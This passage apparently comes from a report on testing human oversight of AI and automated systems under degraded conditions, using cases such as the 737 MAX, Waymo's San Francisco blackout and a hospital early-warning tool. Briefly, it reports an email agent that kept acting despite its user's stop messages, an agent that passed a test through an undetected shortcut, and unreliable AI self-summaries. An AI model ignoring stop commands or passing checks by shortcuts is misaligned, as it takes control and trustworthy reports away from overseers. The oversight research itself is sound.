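The most useful records let a tester separate overrides of wrong outputs from overrides of correct ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, did this for a US hotline that screens reports of child maltreatment. Some of the scores shown to screeners misstated the risk. Screeners were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones, even though overriding the tool's recommendation required a supervisor's approval. This is evidence in favour of oversight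 that a simple count of overrides would not have shown, but it does not establish that screeners caught most of the wrong scores.

It also matters whether each override raised or lowered the risk level. AlgorithmWatch describes a study in which an outside researcher used data from an official 2014 report and found that more than four in five of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong. On those figures, validators could have helped most by lowering risk levels. In Singh and Castillo's data, the tool mostly missed people who did reoffend, so validators would have needed to raise risk levels. The two evaluations used different versions of the tool, so they don't show a trend, but an overseer who had learned to correct overestimates of risk would be badly prepared to correct underestimates.

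### From failure to detection to action

For each known failure, a tester should try to establish when it began, when someone noticed it, when someone acted, and when the action took effect. On the *Royal Majesty*, nearly all of the delay came before anyone noticed the failure, so training the crew to turn the ship faster would have done little good. With Summer Yue's email agent, the delay came after she noticed the problem, when her messages telling it to stop had no effect.

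In a large organisation, the operator, the management and the regulator may learn of a failure on different dates. A tester should record each date separately, because a failure that a dispatcher spots within a minute can continue for weeks if nobody reads her report. The tester should also look for failures that several people noticed but nobody reported.

The average lag makes oversight look better than it is because it leaves out failures that nobody detected. Suppose dispatchers correct 40 of 100 wrong rankings after an average of two minutes and never notice the other 60. The average lag is within the three-minute limit in the ambulance service's claim, but the dispatchers corrected only 40% of the errors, and the claim requires 85%. The service should therefore use an independent audit to identify errors, including those the dispatchers missed, and report the share that dispatchers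 corrected in time.

### Responsibility without authority or time

After an accident, investigators can usually identify the person who approved the output or failed to stop the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and the organisations behind it.

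*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, applies this idea to AI agents. Companies give users pause buttons and approval prompts and tell them they are in control, but a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) lists "fictional human oversight" among the hidden risks of AI and warns that review can be nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Green describes the same shift of blame in government, from agencies and vendors to junior staff.

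RisCanvi shows that having an official involved can protect a system from challenge. AlgorithmWatch reports that judges attribute the decision to the prison administration, not the algorithm. This makes it very difficult for inmates to appeal against their scores, even if officials accept nearly every score the algorithm produces.

A tester who finds "operator error" in an incident report should check whether the operator could have succeeded. The records may show how many minutes she had, how many other cases were waiting, and whether the necessary information was on her screen. They may also show what happened when she or her colleagues had intervened before. If supervisors reversed most earlier overrides, or took an hour to approve them, a low override rate may reflect operators' lack of authority rather than inattention, and more training would not fix that.

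Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access and inspect its records, and set aside working time for those tasks. Their main case studies come from one computational biology laboratory that tested agents on repeatable tasks and reviewed most of the results afterwards. The case studies show in detail why supervising an agent is difficult, but not how often organisations blame people unfairly.

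### Errors that nobody noticed

In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. An ordinary log would have recorded this as a correct output that an overseer rightly accepted, although the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with different flies.

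More detailed logs help only if someone has time to read them. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute. Reviewers cannot safely rely on an AI's own summary of its reasoning instead, because these summaries are often incomplete or wrong.

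Later outcomes can expose some errors that overseers missed. Euronews (2024) reports that Dribia, a Spanish audit firm, examined Catalan justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020 and found that RisCanvi did not detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A validator who sees one file at a time would struggle to notice a pattern like this. The ambulance service could similarly match its calls to hospital records and look for strokes that the software had ranked as non-urgent.

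Outcome data is slow to arrive and incomplete, however. RisCanvi's predictions take five years to check, and a return to prison does not always mean a new offence, because courts sometimes jail people for crimes they committed before their first sentence. The data also covers only people who left prison. If the tool wrongly rated someone as dangerous and officials therefore kept him in prison, no later event would reveal the mistake. Similarly, the hospital records would not include a patient who waited too long for an ambulance and was driven to a hospital in another region.

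The records may also contain few or no examples of the conditions that matter most. A year of calls might include only two nights when the software failed silently while a lone dispatcher was handling 20 calls an hour, and the service would know about those two only because somebody eventually noticed. To find out how many such errors dispatchers miss, the service needs cases where it already knows the right answer, so it has to run an experiment or plant known errors in live work.

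## Choosing which degraded conditions to test

A tester cannot stage every failure. Suppose the ambulance service considers four kinds of wrong ranking, each with and without an alert, three states of the display, three levels of workload, rested and tired dispatchers, and a fast, slow or broken network. These make 432 combinations, and running each one 50 times would take 21,600 trials. The service can test only a few combinations, and a bad choice can mislead it, because dispatchers may pass a test that stages a failure differently from how it really happens. Boeing made this mistake when it tested pilots' responses for the 737 MAX.

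### What can be degraded

A degraded condition can affect the AI's outputs, the information shown to the overseer, the overseer herself, or the control path that carries her commands. Take a hypothetical early-warning tool on a hospital ward. Every 15 minutes it combines each patient's vital signs and latest blood tests into a risk score from 0 to 10. When the score reaches 7, it pages the on-call doctor. A nurse oversees the tool and can page the doctor herself about a patient with a low score, cancel a needless page, or switch the tool off and score patients by hand.

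| What is degraded | Form | Example on the ward | Why the nurse might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's outputs | Abrupt | After a software update, every score drops by three points | She takes the low scores for a quiet night |
| AI's outputs | Gradual | Scores become less accurate over a year as the ward admits older patients | No shift looks different from the one before |
| AI's outputs | Intermittent | A score is wrong only when a blood test arrives late | When she checks again, the score is right |
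| AI's outputs | Biased | Scores are too low for patients on drugs that slow the pulse | The tool is right about most patients, so she trusts it |
| Information shown | Failed sensor | An oxygen sensor sticks at a normal reading | She and the tool rely on the same wrong number |
| Information shown | Conflicting alarms | A bedside monitor sounds while the score stays low | She has to work out which one to believe |
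| Overseer | Workload or staffing | One nurse covers 16 patients instead of eight | She has no time to visit patients with low scores |
| Overseer | Fatigue | It is the eleventh hour of a night shift | She reads the numbers without taking them in |
| Control path | Delay | A page takes ten minutes to reach the doctor | She acts in time, but the doctor arrives late |
| Control path | Lost connection | The page button lights up but sends nothing | She believes that help is coming |

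The table also helps identify whom to test. A nurse on a single shift cannot see a decline that takes a year, so the hospital should test gradual failure on whoever reviews the tool's monthly figures.

Most of these conditions can be silent or announced by an alert, and a tester should treat the two versions as separate conditions. An alert does not always make a failure easier to handle. The overseer can miss it, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did, or the alert can draw her attention to a symptom and away from the cause.

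### How failed instruments mislead operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored research on how operators cope when instruments and displays degrade. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) updates a 2010 report, and many of the experiments it reviews are from before 2010. The 2025 report's definition of "degraded" covers everything from a minor loss of function to complete failure.

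The most realistic experiment took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where two crews of nuclear operators worked through five accident scenarios in a simulator. In one scenario all the instruments worked. In the other four, some readings were missing or wrong, with medium degradation in two and high degradation in two. The crews detected the problem in most scenarios but not all. They usually succeeded when somebody pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against other instruments. Sometimes they opened a valve and saw that a reading did not change as it should have. They missed faults when absorbed in the details of a procedure or in parts of the accident that did not depend on the failed instruments.

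Even when the crews detected the fault, they were confused at first and took longer to manage the accident. Some instrument failures led them to use the wrong procedure. Operators also trusted the displays less when readings were wrong than when they were missing. Two crews were too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

A wrong reading does the most damage when it fits with everything else on the screen. The NRC illustrates this with a tank that has a pipe in and a pipe out. If three sensors measure the level, the inflow and the outflow, and the level sensor drifts upward, the screen shows a rising level while inflow equals outflow. This is impossible, so the operator can tell that a sensor has failed. But if the system has no inflow sensor and calculates inflow from the level and the outflow, the same drift produces a rising level and a matching rise in inflow, so the operator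 sees what looks like a tank filling up.

Reising and Sanderson tested four groups of 11 students who ran a simulated pasteurising plant. Some used a graphical display that drew lines between related values, and others used a conventional diagram. The graphical display gave the best results with a full set of sensors and the worst with a minimal set. In every group except the best one, fewer than half of the diagnoses were correct.

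St-Cyr and Vicente increased sensor error in steps. Twenty students controlled a simulated heating system for 60 trials with a typical industrial level of random error in the sensors. Over the next 50 trials, the researchers multiplied that error by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The students took longer to stabilise the system as the error grew, especially with the graphical display. Students with the simpler display also let the system oscillate more at first, but they recovered at the two highest error levels. The researchers suspected that these students had changed their strategy but could not confirm it. A tester therefore cannot assume that people who cope with a severe fault will also cope with a milder one.

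The NRC warns that most of these studies used students and very simple systems, so the effects may differ in size for professional operators. The tank example applies even to experts, because no one can use two readings to check each other if the screen calculates one from the other.

### The 737 MAX and the alerts that Boeing left out

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. One sensor's reading was enough to trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

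Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing made four assumptions about pilots, consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
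- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force needed on the control column, for example by re-trimming the aircraft.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The test moved the stabilizer at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it was evaluating how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor.

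Boeing rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements were for the design, procedures and training.

In service, three crews faced a faulty sensor that triggered MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. The sensor also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which triggered two more alerts.

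The first was on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018. The stick shaker activated at take-off and continued for the whole flight. After several nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on to their destination, trimming by hand. The captain then reported the airspeed, altitude and control-feel alerts to an engineer.

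On October 29, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. They asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and speed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, though only partly for the last few, and did not use the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

Nine days later the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the signs of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in that position for the rest of the flight. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them after the second nose-down movement. But the aircraft was still out of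 trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data suggest that the motor was reconnected about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people aboard died.

Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, said of these alerts, "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," according to the Daily Herald. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when assuming that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for checking such assumptions and to require cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

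The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that design, training and experience also affect how pilots respond, so we can't tell from the three flights how much difference the alerts alone made. Still, the flights show that the cause of a failure can matter even when the correct response is the same, because the cause determines what else the crew sees and hears. A simulator test should have introduced the fault at the sensor and let it affect every display that used the sensor's reading.

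A more realistic test could still have missed the problem if Boeing had run it only once. The first Lion Air crew landed safely with the same sensor fault as the second crew, whose plane crashed.

### The San Francisco power cut

Boeing's test did not include alerts that the failure would produce. Waymo's procedure in San Francisco worked for one vehicle at a time but not when hundreds were in trouble at once.

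Waymo's driverless robotaxis can send queries to remote staff. When a traffic light is dark, a vehicle should treat the junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from the staff that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

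On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's later filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026) gives a timeline. Some traffic lights had failed as early as noon, but Waymo reported no notable trouble at dark junctions for the first few hours. At about 3 pm it began to recall some vehicles because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests from vehicles rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some vehicles stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

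*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) summarises the city's records of what happened on the streets. Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 pm, and a stationary Waymo vehicle blocked it. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 pm, 911 dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports from the public and city staff peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because suspending it did not clear the vehicles already on the road.

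Waymo told the regulator at a hearing on January 9 that its vehicles had obstructed emergency services in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. It said the number of stalled vehicles was confidential but disclosed figures three weeks later. In the affected area, 829 vehicles had stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The vehicle drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. Some stops had other causes, such as traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the unlit traffic lights. Waymo also pointed out that its vehicles had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions.

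The city's figures are probably too low, because its staff had more urgent work than recording stalled vehicles. The city counted 42 reported incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and at least four vehicles that emergency crews had moved by hand. Waymo knew of two such vehicles. It told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved another 62 (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

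Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED. This can be enough when vehicles need help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, so staff receive about ten requests a minute on average, and they can answer 30. If the vehicles run into trouble independently, the chance of more than 30 requests arriving in a given minute is less than one in a million. But if a power cut raises each vehicle's chance to 4%, about 40 requests a minute arrive at first, and a queue forms. The queue grows until about 250 vehicles are stationary, and it stops there only because waiting vehicles send no new requests. Each vehicle then waits more than eight minutes for an answer that takes seconds to give.

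The power cut was a common cause, a single event that disabled several safeguards at once. It made the vehicles less certain, overloaded the people they relied on, and filled the streets that recovery crews had to use. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, said the surge in requests also delayed answers on the emergency hotline. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who dealt with each vehicle separately might therefore not have been able to clear them. A test with one vehicle at one dark junction would not have revealed these problems.

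### From hazards to a ladder of conditions

The two cases suggest a procedure for choosing conditions, which the hospital could apply to its early-warning tool as follows.

1. *Start with the harm.* The hospital lists the outcomes that the nurse is supposed to prevent, beginning with the worst. One is that a patient deteriorates and no doctor comes within 30 minutes.
2. *Find the causes.* HAZCADS, an electricity industry method that the NRC describes, combines two techniques. Fault tree analysis works backwards from the harm to the breakdowns that could produce it. Systems-theoretic process analysis examines each command and asks how giving it, withholding it or mistiming it could be dangerous, even if nothing has broken. On the ward, one cause might be that blood results stop arriving and the tool continues to use yesterday's.
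3. *Follow each cause to everything it affects.* If the hospital network has failed, the old results will also appear on the nurse's screen, so she can't use them to check the score. Her page to the doctor may travel over the same network.
4. *Look for causes that disable the tool and the nurse together.* The network fault does this. It makes the scores wrong and also takes a nurse off the ward if someone has to collect results from the laboratory on foot.
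5. *Look for failures that resemble something else.* Kim and Seong proposed using a simulator to compare the readings that accidents produce with those that faulty sensors produce. Operators are most likely to confuse the patterns that look alike. On the ward, a deteriorating patient with old blood results can look just like a stable one.
6. *Build a ladder from mild to severe.* Each rung should add one difficulty, so that the tester can see which one makes performance collapse.

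The NRC notes that analysing every display in a modern control room would take considerable effort and suggests concentrating on the actions most vital to safety. The hospital could begin with a single ladder for the network fault:

| Rung | Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tool and network work normally, and the nurse has eight patients | A baseline |
| 1 | Blood results stop arriving, and a banner on the screen announces it | An announced failure |
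| 2 | The same, but without the banner | A silent failure |
| 3 | The same, but the nurse has 16 patients because a colleague is collecting results | Workload from the same cause |
| 4 | The same, but pages now take ten minutes to reach the doctor | A delay in the control path |

On every rung, one patient deteriorates and the tester records how often a doctor arrives within 30 minutes. If this happens in 95% of trials on rung 1, 85% on rung 2 and 40% on rung 3, the hospital learns that its nurses can handle a silent failure at normal staffing but not with a double workload. It could then keep a spare nurse available for network faults. On rung 4 the nurse has ten fewer minutes to notice the problem, so a poor result there may be due to the paging system rather than the nurse.

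The hospital should order the rungs by how hard they are for the nurse, which may differ from how much of the system has failed. A complete crash that blanks the tool's screen is a greater technical failure than rung 2, but anyone can see it. The hospital could repeat rungs 2 and 4 at the end of a night shift to measure the effect of fatigue. It would need separate ladders for failures with different causes, such as biased scores.

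### Conditions that nobody foresaw

A sceptic could object that the procedure misses conditions nobody has thought of, and that these cause the worst accidents. Waymo told the regulator that the power cut presented a "novel challenge", and if that is right, a longer list of scenarios would not have helped.

San Francisco's officials rejected this description, arguing in the SFMTA filing that everyone knows power cuts and earthquakes will happen. "California loses power all the time," the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). There had also been a specific warning on June 8, 2025, when city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company.

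The danger in the 737 MAX was also partly foreseeable. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Investigators of the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 had already reported that a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked speed sensors. In both cases people knew about the individual problems but had not tested them together or at full scale.

This only partly answers the objection, because almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards. Beforehand, the power cut was one of many possible emergencies, and no company can rehearse them all. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that after the power cut he also said regulators should demand proof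 that the company could handle an earthquake. An earthquake drill would have to include damaged roads and failed phone networks as well as dark traffic lights, and a real earthquake would still differ from it.

Varied scenarios can test abilities that are useful in many emergencies, including ones nobody has imagined. The Halden crews found faulty instruments by comparing readings and checking whether the plant responded to their actions, and both habits work for many faults. To find out whether overseers have learned such habits or only memorised particular failures, a tester can keep some scenarios secret from designers, trainers and overseers until the final test. If nurses handle the network fault they have practised but miss an unfamiliar fault of similar difficulty, their good results probably won't carry over to new problems. Secrecy also preserves some of the surprise of a real failure.

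No set of scenarios can provide a success rate for unforeseen conditions, because that would require a random sample of everything that could go wrong, and nobody has the full list. If overseers passed all 20 scenarios in such a sample, there would be 95% confidence that they would fail no more than about 14% of the rest. The results of a real test apply only to the scenarios tested and others that resemble them.

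An organisation can still prepare for unfamiliar causes by monitoring whether its overseers are working within tested limits. If tests show that remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute, the company can keep vehicles off the road when requests approach that number, even if it doesn't know why they are rising. Since the power cut, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. An alert for any sudden increase in requests, whatever the subject, could also give warning in an earthquake.

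## Choosing measures, baselines and the number of trials

On each rung of its ladder, the hospital plans to record how often a doctor reaches the deteriorating patient within 30 minutes. This figure doesn't show which step failed or how many pages were needless. The hospital therefore needs more measures, a baseline to compare them with, and enough trials to rule out luck.

### Five measures

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, argues that evaluations of oversight should measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental workload and recovery. The table replaces workload with the false alarm rate because workload helps explain a result but doesn't show whether oversight succeeded.

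| Measure | Definition | Example on the ward | What to decide before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of errors that the overseer flags | Share of wrong scores that the nurse questions | Does a remark to a colleague count as a flag? |
| False alarm rate | Share of correct outputs that she wrongly flags | Share of correct scores that she questions | Does a quick second look count? |
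| Time to intervene | Time from the start of the failure to her action | Minutes from the first wrong score to her page | Does the clock start at the fault or at its first visible sign? |
| Correctness of the intervention | Share of interventions that fit the failure | She pages a doctor and doesn't just restart the tool | Which responses are acceptable? |
| Recovery | Whether and how soon the work returns to a safe state | Every patient has a current score, worked out by hand if necessary | Who decides that the ward is safe again? |

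Time to intervene is best reported as the share of nurses who acted before the deadline, because an average would leave out those who never acted.

A wrong intervention can be worse than none. If the page button is broken and the nurse responds by switching off the tool, she loses the scores and still hasn't reached a doctor. The hospital should list the acceptable responses before the test, and someone who doesn't know which condition each nurse faced should score the responses. The hospital should also measure recovery separately, because a correct intervention can leave the problem in place. For example, when Waymo suspended its ride service during the San Francisco power cut, the stalled vehicles stayed on the road.

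### Separating poor discrimination from reluctance

The detection rate can fall because overseers have become worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or because they want more evidence before they speak up. A clearer display could help in the first case, but it would do little for people who are afraid of raising a false alarm.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate these causes. Psychologists use the theory to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present. In oversight, the signal is an error by the AI. The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the overseer, who flags the output if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some errors look fine and some correct outputs look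 odd.

Langer and colleagues call the ability to detect errors *sensitivity* and the tendency to report them on given evidence *response bias*. Researchers usually measure sensitivity with d' ("d-prime") and response bias with the criterion c. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

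The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. The measure d' is the distance between the overseer's average suspicion of wrong outputs and her average suspicion of correct ones. If d' is 0, she flags both equally often, so her flags carry no information. The measure c is how far her threshold for flagging is from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag, so she misses more errors and raises fewer false alarms.

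Suppose the hospital compares its nurses' performance with and without up-to-date blood results:

| Condition | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results arrive | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22 |
| Blood results are missing | 50% | 5% | 0 + 1.64 = 1.64 | −½ × (0 − 1.64) = 0.82 |

Although the false alarm rate is lower, d' has fallen and c has risen, which means the nurses discriminate worse and flag less readily. If the hospital persuaded them to flag 10% of correct scores again, they would catch about 64% of the wrong ones, still well below the original 80%. Gan and Gan (2026) calculate in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that people with this sensitivity could catch 79% of errors if the organisation accepted a false alarm rate of 20%.

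The same figures could come from nurses who can tell errors from correct scores as well as ever but do not look at every score. If they ignored three scores in eight and judged the rest as before, they would catch 50% of the errors and wrongly flag about 6% of correct scores. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (2023) lists lapses of attention as one explanation for why people detect fewer signals the longer they monitor. To check for lapses, the hospital could include a few errors so blatant that any nurse who looked would flag them, such as a score of 0 for an unconscious patient. If nurses missed many of these, reducing their workload would make more sense than redesigning the display.

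Estimates of d' also need many cases. For a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, Gan and Gan calculate that 100 wrong and 100 correct cases give a standard error of about 0.25. By the same method, the standard error with blood results available would be about 0.22. The fall of 0.48 in d' would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.65, so the hospital could not rule out that sensitivity had stayed the same. The rise of 0.60 in c would be clear, since its margin would be about ±0.33. With 400 correct cases in each condition, the margin for d' would narrow to about ±0.46, just enough to establish a fall.

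The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common solution is to count half an error, so 50 detections out of 50 become 49.5. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much among wrong outputs as among correct ones. A tester can check this by asking overseers to rate their suspicion of each output, and use a different index if the assumption fails.

Benk and Miller's experiment shows what a tester can miss by looking only at accuracy. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some used an AI that helped them explore the evidence but made no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations had lower values of c, so they needed less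 evidence to say that a theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. The signal was a theme and not an AI error, so the experiment doesn't show whether recommendations make overseers flag more or fewer errors.

Signal detection theory can also apply to unfair outputs, but Langer and colleagues point out that the tester must first choose a standard of fairness. Empirical work on this is recent. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) describes its analysis as a first step beyond using the theory only as a conceptual framework.

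### Comparing the pair with the AI alone and with people alone

To establish that oversight improves decisions, the tester has to compare joint performance (the accuracy of the final decisions the person and the AI make together) with the accuracy of the AI alone and with the unassisted baseline. Good detection and false alarm rates aren't enough to establish this.

Suppose each of the tool's scores amounts to a yes-or-no answer about whether a patient needs a doctor, and the nurse reverses every answer she flags. Then:

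gain in accuracy = (error rate × detection rate) − (share of correct outputs × false alarm rate)

If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the nurse has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, she corrects 4% of all answers and changes another 9.5% from right to wrong. Accuracy falls from 95% to 89.5%. She would improve on the tool only if it were wrong in more than about 11% of cases. Sterz and colleagues observe that organisations often adopt an AI system because they expect it to outperform the experts who then oversee it, so this problem is common.

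Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that oversight may count as successful if the human and AI together either perform better than the AI alone or no worse than the human alone. The table applies both criteria to the ward, using the detection and false alarm rates from the earlier example and assumed accuracies for the tool and for nurses working alone.

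| Condition | Tool alone | Nurses alone | Nurses with the tool | Better than the tool alone? | At least as good as nurses alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results arrive | 95% | 85% | 89.5% | No | Yes |
| Blood results are missing | 60% | 80% | 77% | Yes | No |

The hospital would get more accurate answers by leaving the tool unsupervised when data are normal and by switching it off when data are missing. Yet oversight would pass in both conditions if it had to meet only one of the two criteria.

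Schlicker and colleagues had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with an AI that became less accurate over four stages. In the first stage the AI was right 90% of the time, but joint accuracy was only 81%. In the three later stages joint accuracy was higher than the AI's but lower than that of physicians working alone. In the last stage joint accuracy was 58%, but every AI recommendation was wrong, so one correct answer would have been enough to outperform the AI.

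For a degraded condition, the hospital should therefore require the nurses to do at least as well with the tool as without it. Whether nurses using the tool outperform the tool alone matters more in normal operation, because it shows whether their interventions improve the results. Gaube and colleagues use the term "synergy" for cases where nurses using the tool outperform both the tool alone and the nurses alone.

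Accuracy treats a missed deterioration and a needless page as equally bad. To weigh them differently, a tester can use the expected cost:

expected cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate)

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this formula to language models that review other systems' work. When the reviewing models also saw a detailed record of how the work was done, their miss rate fell from 1.4% to 0%, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. With 500 flawed and 500 correct items, that is seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The detailed record is therefore worth providing only if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. These figures don't measure human reviewers, but a hospital faces the same trade-off.

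The comparison should use the same people and equally difficult cases, in the same degraded condition. Missing blood results also make it harder for a nurse to score patients by hand, so a baseline from a normal day would be too high. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, half the participants classified each heart sound before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their unassisted accuracy did not change significantly across the four stages, which makes it less likely that harder recordings caused the fall in joint accuracy.

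Small differences can still be due to chance. Suppose the tool is wrong in 40 of 200 cases, and nurses correct 24 of its errors but change 16 correct answers to wrong ones. Joint accuracy is 84%, compared with 80% for the tool alone. If each of these 40 changes were equally likely to correct or introduce an error, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 27% of the time.

### What averages and trust ratings hide

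The ambulance service's dispatchers could have a high overall detection rate and still miss most of the life-threatening errors. Suppose a test contains 1,000 wrong rankings. In 980 of them, a patient with a minor injury waits a little too long, and in the other 20, the software ranks a stroke or cardiac arrest as non-urgent. If dispatchers catch 931 of the minor errors and five of the severe ones, their overall detection rate is 93.6%, even though they miss 15 of the 20 severe errors.

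One remedy is to give severe errors more weight in the average, but the result then depends on the weights, and a reader can't see how many severe errors got through. Setting a separate threshold for each level of severity is clearer. Severe errors are rare in ordinary work, so the service will have to stage more of them.

Averages can also hide differences between conditions, so a system can look safer overall but be more dangerous when its automation fails. Gan and Gan simulated organisations whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The organisation with the best checker missed 8.8% of errors overall, while the one with the worst missed 15%. But when their checkers were unavailable, the first missed 41.3% and the second 23%, because the first organisation's staff had maintained less of their own skill. These figures come from a model, not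 real organisations.

The same can happen with people. If nine dispatchers each catch 92% of errors and the tenth catches 22%, the average is 85%. The service would meet its target, but patients would be poorly protected whenever the tenth dispatcher worked alone at night.

Asking overseers how much they trust the system is much easier than staging failures, but their answers are a poor substitute for observing their behaviour. As the AI's accuracy in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment fell from 90% to 0%, participants' average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Confidence was also misleading, because participants who classified the sounds before seeing the AI's recommendation became less confident in their own judgement even though their unassisted accuracy had not fallen.

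Even a large fall in trust would not prove that people were catching errors. Trust is a general attitude to the system, and an overseer who distrusts everything may reject correct and wrong outputs equally often, which gives a d' of 0. Trust ratings can help explain why people missed errors, but they should not count towards a pass.

### How many trials a claim needs

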